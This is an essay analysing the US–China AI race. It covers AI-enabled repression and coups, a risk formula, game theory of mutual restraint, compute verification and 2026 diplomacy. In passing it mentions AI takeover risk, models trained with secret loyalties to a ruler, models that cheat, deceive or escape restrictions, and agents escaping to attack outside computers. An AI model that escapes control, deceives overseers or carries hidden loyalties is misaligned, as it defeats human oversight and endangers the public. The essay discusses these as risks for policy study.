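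The best evidence for his fear comes from Xinjiang, the region in western China where the government has detained huge numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. According to Anthropic, security agencies there used facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications to repress people "at a scale that humans alone could not achieve". Anthropic campaigns for a tougher policy on China, but independent investigators have described much the same system. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app in 2019 and found that it prompted officers to investigate people for things like using too much electricity. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

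Xinjiang shows that the Party will use AI for mass repression when it feels threatened. It is weaker evidence that repression can work without human enforcers, because the authorities recruited tens of thousands of extra police, and officers still had to question and detain the people the software picked out. Amodei predicts that AI will take over those jobs too.

Dictators also die, and their successors often change course. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how AI could prevent such changes. A regime can never be sure that its human supporters will stay loyal, but it might be able to build AI supporters that are permanently loyal. AI might also let rulers make binding commitments that last indefinitely. If a single government ruled the world, no foreign rival could defeat it or show its citizens a better way to live, so its constitution might survive for an extremely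 long time.

A China-led transition would be more dangerous for foreigners if China used AI abroad as well as at home. Amodei thinks a country without comparable AI would be as helpless against one that had it as mice at war with humans. He isn't sure nuclear weapons would help, partly because an attacker might be able to take over a country through surveillance and propaganda alone, with no obvious moment for the victim to threaten a nuclear response. Anthropic reports that China's army is already buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that Chinese exports of surveillance technology help autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent.

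China might also dominate other countries economically. Chhabra told the Senate that the Party wants to make China independent of foreign suppliers and the rest of the world dependent on Chinese suppliers. A country that ran its hospitals and power grid on Chinese AI might do as Beijing asked even without a threat of force. That would be a serious loss of independence, but far less severe than a global dictatorship.

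Amodei also fears a world of autocratic blocs, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where no power can conquer the others but each represses its own people. China's government wouldn't need the world's best AI to repress its citizens, since models a few months behind would probably be good enough. Much of the suffering he describes could therefore happen in China even if the United States led, so a fair comparison should count only the difference between a Chinese lead and an American one.

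An American lead would help people in China only if the democracies used it to restrain the Communist Party there. Amodei thinks a dominant coalition of democracies could do this, and he wants an international taboo on the worst uses of AI. Outsiders have had little success in changing how Beijing treats the Uyghurs. They might have more with overwhelmingly superior AI, but using it that way could start a war.

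### Reasons to expect a smaller loss

Alexander comes close to the opposite view in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He imagines that someone controls a singularity, a burst of AI-driven progress that compresses thousands of years of advances into a few. He doubts that Xi Jinping would put anyone in camps after that. Xi detained the Uyghurs because he feared a revolt, he argues, and nobody could revolt against a ruler with such power. Wealth would also be so abundant that rulers would gain nothing by depriving anyone of it.

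Alexander admits that his argument depends heavily on the ruler not being a sadist, but he thinks Xi, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg all meet that condition. He concludes that who rules isn't important enough to justify lowering humanity's chance of survival.

Fear of revolt doesn't explain everything the Party does. A commenter in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, an online debate from 2025, points out that Xi keeps restricting video games and boy bands, though neither was a serious threat to his rule. A ruler who disapproves of how people live might interfere more once AI made it easy. China's government might also spend several years with very capable AI while still having enemies to fear. It could build a system of repression in those years and never dismantle it.

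In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, Oscar Delaney (posting as OscarD, 2025) takes a position between Amodei's and Alexander's. He thinks the CCP might let people speak more freely than they can today if it were certain of staying in power. Tiny drones could incapacitate anyone who attempted violence, so the government would no longer need to police opinions in advance. But he notes that authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed their control even when secure, and that free speech is worth less if it can't change anything. On balance, he tentatively expects people in such a future to be fairly well off.

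Delaney still wants the United States to lead, because he thinks the best futures depend on moral progress. Over the past few centuries people have come to care more about peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals, and he believes most of this change began in the West. A liberal society is more likely to take strange new moral ideas seriously. If civilisation spreads through space, the difference between a pretty good future and an excellent one could be enormous. So someone could expect no camps under Chinese leadership and still think it would lose most of the future's potential value.

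He adds that Taiwan shares much of China's culture but is far more liberal, which suggests that the problem is China's system of government rather than Chinese values. That also gives some reason for hope, because systems of government can change.

The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that belief in eternal divine punishment is also more common in the West. A future that took that belief seriously could be appalling. He is torn, and might even slightly prefer a Chinese-dominated future despite his family's history with the Party. David Althaus answered with a survey in which 16% to 19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed creating eternal punishment for people who deserved it, compared with 10% to 14% of Americans. Wei Dai suspected that many Chinese participants had answered carelessly, though one of the researchers said the main result held with or without the attention checks.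 But ordinary people's opinions may matter little if a few leaders control the AI.

Within a few years of Mao's death in 1976, his successors had abandoned much of his economic policy while keeping the Party in power. A Chinese government with advanced AI might change just as much, unless Xi or a successor had already used AI to make his policies permanent.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure, because they can't frighten software into confessing or complying, and because AI that replaces workers could leave them with many angry, unemployed citizens. The argument about software applies only if the government can't control its AI. Unemployment could be a problem even for a government that fully controls its AI, but an enormously wealthy one could pay people to stay quiet, or it might use robot police to suppress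 unrest instead.

All of this matters less to the rest of the world if a Chinese lead is too small to bring dominance, which Delaney thinks is possible and which is likely according to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. A commenter in the 2025 debate says the choice is usually between China getting the same AI as the United States 6 to 12 months later and getting it 3 to 6 months later, and rarely between American and Chinese AI. An American slowdown that shortened the gap to 3 to 6 months would still leave the United States ahead.

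### Whether American leadership would stay democratic

American control of AI could also give a few people too much power. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group could use AI to seize power even in an established democracy. It thinks heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to try.

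*AI-enabled coups* makes an argument similar to Amodei's about autocracies. It points out that even dictators now rely on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to help. AI that was better than the best human experts at strategy, hacking and designing weapons could replace many of them. A president might insist that the government's AI systems obey the president personally, or a company's leaders might secretly train a model to serve them and then sell it to the army. A small group could also keep the most dangerous abilities to itself.

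Amodei shares this worry. He ranks democratic governments second among the possible abusers of AI, after the Chinese Communist Party, and puts AI companies like his own further down the list. He would forbid governments to use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. He thinks the US government could probably record every conversation on every street corner under existing law. Nobody could have listened to all those recordings before, but AI could transcribe them and work out how loyal most citizens were.

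*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that have helped different kinds of government control or repress people. It finds the same weaknesses in democracies and autocracies, such as too much trust in automation, huge combined databases and gaps in oversight. Many of the systems weren't especially advanced. The comparison is good evidence that democracies can build the tools of repression, but it doesn't show that they use them on the scale of Xinjiang.

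The United States has more ways than China to correct its mistakes. One commenter in the 2025 debate thinks poorly of the current American leaders but still prefers that the United States lead, because voters could change its direction several times before anything became permanent. Another thinks China would share the wealth from AI more fairly, because it has kept its corporations under control while American workers' wages stagnated. The first commenter answers that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism", and that American politics could shift quickly if AI made most people's work worthless. The argument from elections is strong, but a successful coup would end those elections.

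The risk of American tyranny makes a Chinese lead less bad by comparison, though perhaps by less than people expect. Suppose a China-led future is worth half as much as one led by a healthy American democracy, and an American lead has a 20% chance of ending in a coup that is as bad as a China-led future. The American-led future is then worth 90% as much, on average, as one led by a healthy democracy, and the China-led future is 44% worse than the American-led one instead of 50%. Even if the chance of a coup were 50%, the China-led future would still be a third worse.

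### Working out the trade-off

Some simple algebra shows how the danger of a Chinese lead compares with the danger of racing. Give a US-led future a value of 1, and a catastrophe such as human extinction or permanent loss of control a value of 0. A China-led future is worth 1 − d, where d is the share of the value that Chinese leadership would lose. Let x be the chance of catastrophe under a given policy, and q the chance that China leads if there is no catastrophe. On average, the policy is worth

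(1 − x)(1 − dq).

The first factor is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the second is how good the future would then be on average.

These values are only illustrative. If the United States races, x is 0.20 and q is 0.10. If it slows down, x is 0.15 and q is 0.30.

- Racing is worth 0.80 × (1 − 0.10d) = 0.80 − 0.08d.
- Slowing down is worth 0.85 × (1 − 0.30d) = 0.85 − 0.255d.

With these inputs, slowing down gains 0.05 through greater safety and loses 0.175d because China is more likely to lead, so it is the better policy if d is below about 0.29. Someone who thinks a China-led future would be a tenth worse than an American one should favor slowing down, and someone who thinks it would be half as good should favor racing.

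The answer depends heavily on the other inputs. With the figures for racing held fixed, the table shows how large d can be before slowing down becomes the worse choice.

| Chance of catastrophe if the US slows down | China leads with 15% chance | China leads with 30% chance | China leads with 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 15% | Any d up to 1 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| 10% | Any d up to 1 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

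If slowing down cuts the risk to 15% and raises China's chance of leading only from 10% to 15%, even someone who thinks a China-led future would be worthless should prefer to slow down. If it raises China's chance to 50%, only people who think a China-led future would be a fairly small loss should prefer to slow down. So whether China would overtake or only follow can matter as much as how badly it would behave.

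By this calculation, a testing law is much easier to defend than a pause, if it costs as little as *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates. If such a law raised China's chance of leading by half a percentage point and lowered the chance of catastrophe by the same amount, it would be worth having as long as a China-led transition would be less bad than a catastrophe (d below 1).

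The risk x must include catastrophes that Chinese systems cause. Suppose that AI built in the United States has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if the country races and 12% if it slows down, while AI built in China has a 25% chance either way. Suppose also that slowing down raises the chance that China builds it first from 10% to 30%. Slowing down then reduces the total risk from 20.5% to 15.9%, or by less than five percentage points instead of eight. If Chinese systems had a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total would fall only from 22% to 20.4%, and slowing down would be better only if d were below about 0.13.

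A war over AI that killed most of humanity would also count toward x. Delaney is unsure whether a larger American lead would make war more or less likely, so this risk could raise or lower the total. The formula also treats leadership as all or nothing. If China were only slightly ahead, or led in factories but not in weapons, the loss would be smaller than d.

### Why careful people disagree, and what could change their minds

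Alexander's argument implies that d is close to zero, and Delaney's implies that it could be large even if nobody suffers much. Amodei calls preventing a global totalitarian dictatorship one of the highest priorities. Someone who shared his fears might put d at 1, or higher if permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction.

d also depends on whose interests are counted. Americans would lose their own government's power as well as whatever the world lost, so their d may be higher than other people's. The person who started the 2025 debate is neither American nor Chinese and saw no obvious reason to favor either country. An American official may reasonably give extra weight to Americans, but can't then claim that the result is best for humanity.

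How China uses its current AI could narrow the disagreement about d. If surveillance let the Party cut its police and other security staff without losing any control, Amodei's fear of repression without enforcers would look much more realistic. If the Party instead allowed more dissent in places where it felt secure, that would support Alexander's view. A US law against mass surveillance by AI would make an American lead more valuable, as would reliable tests for hidden loyalties in the models the US government uses.

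People also disagree about how much a delay would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Greenblatt (2025) estimates in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* that the chance of an AI takeover is 7% if countries cooperate closely and spend about ten years on safety, and 75% if there is almost no dedicated effort. If slowing down cut the risk by that much, it would be better than racing even if a China-led future were worthless and China had a 75% chance of leading. But without that cooperation, a few months of delay in the United States alone might lower the risk by only one or two percentage points, and people who expect so little from a delay should worry much more about a Chinese lead.

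It is also easy to count the same harm twice. In *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, another online discussion, one commenter attributes roughly two fifths of the harm of a Chinese win to a higher risk of AI takeover and the rest to a worse future if there is no takeover. Only the second part belongs in d. Another complains that some people say they fear Chinese carelessness or Chinese values depending on who is listening. Anyone using the formula has to keep these two fears separate, because more care by Chinese developers would reduce x without making a China-led future any freer.

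The training delays at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 could provide some evidence about whether a delay makes models safer. The companies' evaluators could record what safety researchers did with the time, then test whether the next models cheat, deceive or break out of their restrictions less often than earlier ones. Since safety methods improve anyway, it would help to compare the new models with ones trained without a delay. A longer delay would look more worthwhile if a few weeks produced a clear improvement, and less so if researchers spent the time waiting for better models to study.

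The remaining disagreement is about irreversible outcomes. Futurism's *In Excelsis AI* quotes Amodei on the "genuine tension" between building AI carefully and staying ahead of authoritarian countries. Of the two outcomes he fears, extinction would certainly be permanent, while a dictatorship might be. People who want to keep humanity's options open may give extra weight to that difference. Others think endless tyranny would be so terrible that even a small chance of it should dominate the decision.

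The chance that Chinese rule would be permanent strongly affects d. Suppose permanent rule by the Party would destroy 90% of the future's value, while a few decades of it would destroy 5%. If the chance of permanent rule is 20%, d is 0.22, and slowing down is the better policy with the original inputs. If the chance is 60%, d is 0.56 and racing is better.

Researchers could learn more about this chance by testing how durable an AI system's loyalty is. They could train a model to serve an imaginary ruler, have another team try to retrain it for a successor, and repeat the experiment as models become more capable. They would also need to check whether the model passed its loyalty on to new models it helped train. If the second team usually succeeded, a later leader could more easily undo what an earlier one had done, as Mao's successors did. If the loyalty survived, a dictator's death would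 no longer offer much hope of change, in China or elsewhere.

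## Whether restraint can be made conditional or reciprocal

The United States would risk much less by slowing down if China slowed down too. Whether Beijing would accept a limit and keep to it depends partly on what each government could gain by racing while the other held back.

### When holding back pays

Suppose each government scores the possible outcomes like this, with higher scores being better:

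| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 1 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

With these scores, a government does best by matching the other's choice. If the other government holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) on average, or 1 + 3p, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is better if p is above 50%.

If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 2 + 3p, which is always one point more than holding back. So both governments race, and each gets 2 points when it could have had 4 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. They call the version where racing alone is worth only 3 a trust dilemma, because each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

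Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. If superintelligence would be militarily decisive, as supporters of racing usually believe, a rival might attack the project before it succeeded. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, they could use it to overthrow their own constitution. A country that raced alone would have to survive all of these dangers to benefit from winning. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

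Katzke and Futerman assign illustrative scores of 10 to mutual restraint, 2 to racing alone, 1 to mutual racing and 0 to restraint alone. With those scores, a country does better on average by holding back if the other country is more than 11% likely to hold back too.

People who want to race would choose different scores. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute as writing that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Someone who expects the winner to keep control of its AI, and doesn't expect the loser to attack, could easily score racing alone above mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman's argument is also much weaker against someone who wants a large but not decisive advantage, since China would have less reason to attack. They accept that a country can pursue a general technological lead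 without racing to superintelligence.

On September 8, 2026, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). His position fits either set of scores, because even in a trust dilemma, a government that is sure its rival will race should race too. He didn't say what he would want if China were willing to stop.

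Being able to catch a cheater makes holding back less risky. Suppose a country that held back had an 80% chance of catching its rival early enough to start racing again. Holding back alone would then be worth 1.8 instead of 1 (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1). If racing alone was still worth 3, holding back would be the better choice if the other country was more than about 17% likely to do the same.

Cheating would also become less attractive. Suppose a cheater gets 5 points if it succeeds and 2 if its rival catches it in time. With an 80% chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth 2.6 points on average, less than the 4 points from mutual restraint, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma. With these scores, the same change occurs whenever the chance of detection is above one in three.

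The inspections therefore don't have to be perfect. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. A government that cared only about its own survival would build it. An agreement could change that decision by bringing the chance that China builds one below 10%.

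### Limits with a condition attached

The simplest conditional limit depends on the size of the American lead. Congress might cap the compute that companies use for research, have an agency estimate the lead every three months, and let the cap lapse if the estimate fell below six months. Amodei proposes a similar rule, that democracies should slow down only by as much as they are ahead. The United States wouldn't have to trust China under such a limit, because China wouldn't have to promise anything.

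Such a law would be hard to apply, because estimates of the lead differ so much. In 2026 one method put a leading Chinese model three months behind and another put one eight months behind, so the cap would have lapsed under the first and stayed under the second. Delays in measurement matter too. If the lead is nine months and American companies move at half speed while Chinese ones continue at full speed, the lead falls to six months after half a year. If the agency takes three more months to notice, the lead falls to four and a half.

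This kind of limit also gives China no reason to slow down. If Chinese companies slowed, American companies could stay ahead for longer, and if Chinese companies sped up, the American limit would end. To reward Chinese restraint, a limit would have to tighten or loosen based on what China did as well as how far behind it was.

The two governments could instead agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a limit in both countries. It might work like this:

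1. They define the signs, such as a model that can carry out AI research without human help, or agents that escape and attack outside computers.
2. A company that sees one tells its own government, which alerts the other.
3. Testers from both countries examine the evidence.
4. Both countries stop training models above an agreed size until the testers are satisfied or a fixed period runs out.

An agreement like this is relatively easy to sign because neither side gives up anything until a warning sign appears. It also fits the condition Chinese state television set before the September 2026 talks, to separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wanted the two governments to start with a narrow definition of such threats and expand it later.

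The broadcaster's other condition was that American rules must bind American companies, with outside audits. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met it. The US government had already taken Anthropic's models off the market for weeks without restricting Chinese open models, and Illinois will require independent audits from January 2028. But the administration has kept its framework for reviewing frontier models secret, so Chinese officials can't check how strict it is.

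Muhammad Amir, a researcher in international relations, doubts that a limit triggered by warning signs would last. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, he argues that each side would have to slow down while suspecting that the other had not. Such a limit also relies on companies to find and report the warning signs first, and a company that doesn't want to stop has a reason not to look very hard. OpenAI had no such reason in July 2026, and it still took 11 days to discover what its agents were doing.

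### Going first

A government can also stop first and ask its rival to match it. Lifland proposes this for the United States, and Irving proposes a similar move for a company. Washington might announce that no American company would train a model above a certain size for 90 days, let outsiders confirm this, and say exactly what China would have to do in return. If China matched the limit, the two governments could extend it and add stronger checks. If not, American companies would resume. A complete halt of 90 days would use up half of a six-month lead if China carried on at full speed, so the first move might have to be smaller.

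A smaller first step would be to publish research on keeping AI under control. The Center for American Progress recommends that both countries do this, and suggests that the United States might share some safety practices even if China didn't reciprocate. Americans would be safer if Chinese developers used them, especially in open-weight models that anyone can download. Sharing this work seems sensible, but it would be a weak test of whether China would accept a limit, because China could use the research without slowing down.

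Countries have restrained themselves first and had a rival follow. On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove similar weapons from its ships. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Eight days later, Mikhail Gorbachev announced matching cuts that did not depend on a treaty or inspections. American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all of these promises, but the two countries still withdrew thousands of weapons.

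Circumstances helped, because the Soviet Union was falling apart after a failed coup and both governments were afraid that someone might steal a warhead or fire one without permission. Each also kept thousands of long-range weapons, so it could still deter an attack. The fear of losing control is a good parallel with AI, but a government that thought superintelligence could disable its nuclear forces would feel much less safe giving up the race.

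The United States also renounced biological weapons on its own, with much worse results. President Richard Nixon announced the decision on November 25, 1969, and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. The Soviet Union signed an international ban in 1972 but secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The ban had no inspections, and Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a Soviet scientist defected in 1989. According to several accounts, some Soviet officials thought the Americans were cheating too.

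The lack of inspections can't fully explain the difference, because the 1991 cuts had none either. Gorbachev wanted to get rid of the weapons he gave up, while the Soviet leaders of the 1970s wanted biological weapons and saw a chance to build them unobserved. A first move by the United States would therefore work best if Chinese leaders already wanted to slow down but were afraid to do it alone. If they didn't want to, the United States would need a way to find out quickly. Nixon could risk being wrong because he still had nuclear weapons. The United States might be able to take a similar risk with a short AI pause, but perhaps not with a long one.

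### A verified treaty

MIRI published a draft agreement in November 2025 that goes much further. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates it took to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Countries would find their AI chips and move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to declared sites, where inspectors could monitor how the chips were used. Countries would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using safe existing AI.

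The limit is as low as 16 chips because of how slowly that many can train a large model. An H100 does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations. Someone with a few chips in a basement could not do much, and anyone with thousands would have to hide a large building. MIRI thinks the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it soon, but admits that they don't yet have the political will.

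The pause in Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would begin and end regardless of what China did, so American companies could even resume while Chinese ones were still stopped. Sanders's model is the treaty between Reagan and Gorbachev, but his bill doesn't make the pause depend on a similar one. Congress could make the pause conditional, for example by having it expire after a year unless China had adopted a comparable limit and allowed others to check it.

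### What inspectors could check

Inspectors would have better evidence about chips than about ideas. The main methods would each reveal something different:

| Method | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip locations | Where declared chips are and whether someone has moved them | Smuggled chips and any that a country never declared |
| Satellite pictures | New data centres and roughly how large they are | What the computers inside are doing |
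| Power records | Large sites that nobody declared | Small sites, or large ones with their own generators |
| Inspectors on site | Whether a declared data centre is training a large model | Work done somewhere else |
| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and research on better methods | Projects whose staff are loyal or frightened |

To track chips, inspectors would first need to know how many there are. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total compute is so uncertain that a Chinese declaration could omit a million chips and still look plausible. American records are better, but Chinese officials would still want to check them.

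How much a hidden stock of chips matters depends on its size. Suppose training a new frontier model takes 10^27 operations. A secret site with 100,000 H100s would need more than nine months and about 150 megawatts of power, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. Satellite images and power records would have a good chance of revealing it. A site with 10,000 H100s could pass for an ordinary factory, but it would need almost eight years to train the same model.

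Better algorithms would change this. If they cut the compute needed for a given model by two thirds every year, then after two years the smaller site could train the same model in less than 11 months. This is why Carlsmith worries about algorithms, and why MIRI would restrict research on them. A ban on research is harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a few people can make progress with a small cluster and a whiteboard. Any agreement that didn't restrict research would have to lower its limits regularly.

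The amount of warning would vary too. If a country had to build a new data centre, others would have a year or more to notice, but a country that moved existing chips from serving customers to training could start within days, and satellite images would show no change. Inspectors inside the building might notice quickly, since training a large model usually requires much more communication between chips than answering users does. But companies now partly train models by having them attempt problems millions of times, which looks a lot like serving users. Inspectors might have to examine some of the software to tell the two apart.

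Governments would be reluctant to allow inspections. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is so rare because it is hard for inspections to reveal enough to prove that a country is complying without revealing so much that they endanger its security. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence projects could avoid this problem, because such projects would look different from ordinary commercial AI, and a country could keep its military AI in separate buildings. That was more convincing when they wrote it in 2024, because frontier companies now use the same kinds of chips, and often the same models, for research, customers and government work.

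Amir writes that an inspector can't examine a model the way they would examine a reactor, and he is right. But he also describes compute as distributed across the global economy, although the most advanced chips come from very few companies. Those companies could record every new chip they sold, which would help with future chips but not with the millions already in use.

A warning is useful only if the country that receives it can resume development. If China cheated for two months before inspectors noticed, and American companies needed another month to restart, they would lose up to three months relative to China. The United States could absorb that loss if it had a six-month lead, but not if the two countries were level. Three months could also bring much more progress if AI systems were doing the research. A lead therefore complements a verified agreement, because it leaves room for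 inspectors to detect cheating late.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

So far the US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other. Trump and Xi met in May 2026, and officials planned an AI dialogue to follow. Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20 and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that they did not discuss chip export controls. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called the September meeting the countries' first AI dialogue, though Biden administration officials had discussed AI with Chinese officials in Geneva in 2024.

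Xi then visited Washington from September 23 to 25. He pressed for AI safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted them, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). China published a list of eight outcomes in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), with AI seventh. According to the list, the countries will hold an AI dialogue about risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The list contains no limit on AI development.

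In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Wu (2026) describes the Chinese statement as light on details. The White House said in its own statement that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The Center for American Progress had suggested five results for September. The governments produced one, the incident channel, and part of another by setting a date for further talks. China's list includes no definition of a serious threat, no promise to publish safety research and no statement about slowing down.

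On November 10 Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out. Those details matter because calls between the two governments can go unanswered. China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

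Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In the Chinese-language account, Xi calls for coordination against AI risks and for keeping AI under human control, and Trump calls for cooperation on superintelligence, energy and farm products. New American restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect the same day.

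The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account doesn't mention this agreement. More than a week later, neither government had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

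Amir favours these two measures, crisis communication and human control over lethal force, because a country benefits from them whatever its rival does. An army that lets its own weapons escalate without permission endangers itself first. Such measures are therefore easier to agree on, but they are weak evidence that either country would accept a limit on frontier models, because a country that kept to that limit while its rival cheated could end up worse off than if it had never agreed.

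### Whether either side has a reason to bargain

Both countries would lose if AI escaped human control, so both can gain from a slower race even if it doesn't change who is likely to win. Sceptics say that neither the country ahead nor the country behind has a reason to make a deal, but that would be true only if all that mattered was who came first.

Suppose a race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe and, if it doesn't, the United States has a 90% chance of coming first. Each country values first place at 1, second place at 0.5 and catastrophe at 0. The race is then worth 0.76 to the United States and 0.44 to China. If both slowed down, and this cut the risk of catastrophe to 5% without changing the other odds, the values would rise to 0.90 and 0.52. Both countries would be better off, although China would still probably come second.

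The gain from the agreement disappears if one government doesn't believe in the danger. If Chinese leaders thought a race had only a 6% chance of catastrophe, the agreement would be worth almost nothing to them. The sceptics' objection is therefore partly a claim about what leaders believe, which can change after an accident.

China might also hope to do better than second place by letting the United States slow down alone. Roussel and colleagues model this temptation with a leader and a follower that each choose between pausing and racing. In the model, a racing country that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A country that pauses can still win, because the pause is temporary and only slows it down. The outcome depends on the size of the lead, the advantage from winning, the cost of a catastrophe and how uncertain the countries are about whether they can build superintelligence.

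If a catastrophe would be terrible enough, both countries pause even without trusting each other. If the harm seems small compared with the advantage of winning, both race. Between these extremes, both may be willing to pause if each trusts the other, or the leader may pause while the follower races to overtake it. Americans who make the China objection fear that last outcome.

In a simplified version, winning is worth 1, second place is worth 0, and the follower is sure to overtake if it races while the leader pauses. Racing then gives the follower an 85% chance of winning and a 15% chance of catastrophe. It should race unless a catastrophe would be more than about 5.7 times as bad as winning would be good (0.85 ÷ 0.15). If second place is worth 0.3, that threshold falls to about 3.7. Making second place more valuable therefore makes the follower more willing to pause.

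The United States could make an agreement more attractive to China by sharing the benefits of AI, giving China access to safe American models, or promising not to use a lead to threaten the Chinese government. It could also relax its chip controls in exchange for a limit on frontier training. Beijing would probably value that offer most, but Washington kept the controls out of the September talks, and Amodei, who praises the incident channel, would also keep the controls. If China gets neither chips nor a better chance of catching up, it gains mainly safety from an agreement. That might be enough for leaders who are truly frightened, but few others would accept those terms.

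The leader has reasons to bargain early. Roussel and colleagues find, much as Armstrong and his co-authors did, that rivals are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. The United States also has more to offer while China still needs American chips. Roussel and colleagues also find that moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause more attractive, so an agreement may be easier to reach before the technology looks certain to work.

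Two of the paper's authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. Readers can check the paper's mathematics, but its claim that a pause is becoming more likely depends on how governments see the danger. Part of the evidence for that claim is polling in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. American opinion may influence Washington, but it is weak evidence of what Xi would accept.

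A request for talks can also backfire. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted an AI dialogue because it was afraid of losing the race. Anyone who believes that might advise Beijing to wait for a better offer. The United States could reduce this problem by accepting a limit on its own companies first, as Chinese state television demanded. A country that only wanted to slow its rival would be unlikely to do that.

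### What would show that reciprocity works

The incident channel is the easiest test. If agents escaped from another American company, Washington could tell Beijing before the news became public and see whether it got a useful reply. A Chinese warning about an accident at a Chinese company would be stronger evidence, because the government would be admitting an embarrassment it could have hidden. The two sides could also hold unannounced drills to see how quickly each answers.

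A small limit adopted by both countries would be better evidence of whether China would keep a larger agreement, provided that keeping the limit required some sacrifice. For example, both governments could make companies wait 30 days before using a new model to build the next one, and let outside testers confirm this at one company in each country. Suppose American officials think there is only a 10% chance that China would keep the larger agreement. Suppose also that China would match the 30-day rule 80% of the time if it meant to keep that agreement, and 30% of the time if it meant to cheat. If China matched the rule, the officials should raise their estimate to about 23%, which is above the 17% needed to make holding back worthwhile in the example with good detection. If the rule were so easy to keep that a cheater would match it 70% of the time, they should raise their estimate only to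 about 11%.

Governments could also test the inspections before relying on them. The United States and Britain might first let each other's inspectors into one commercial data centre, then invite China to take part. The hosts would secretly start a large training run at some point in the year and record how long the inspectors took to find it. They could disguise the run as ordinary customer traffic or split it among several buildings. If the inspectors usually found it within a week, a country that held back would lose little to a cheater. If they needed three months or missed it, a limit would be safe only for a country with a long lead.
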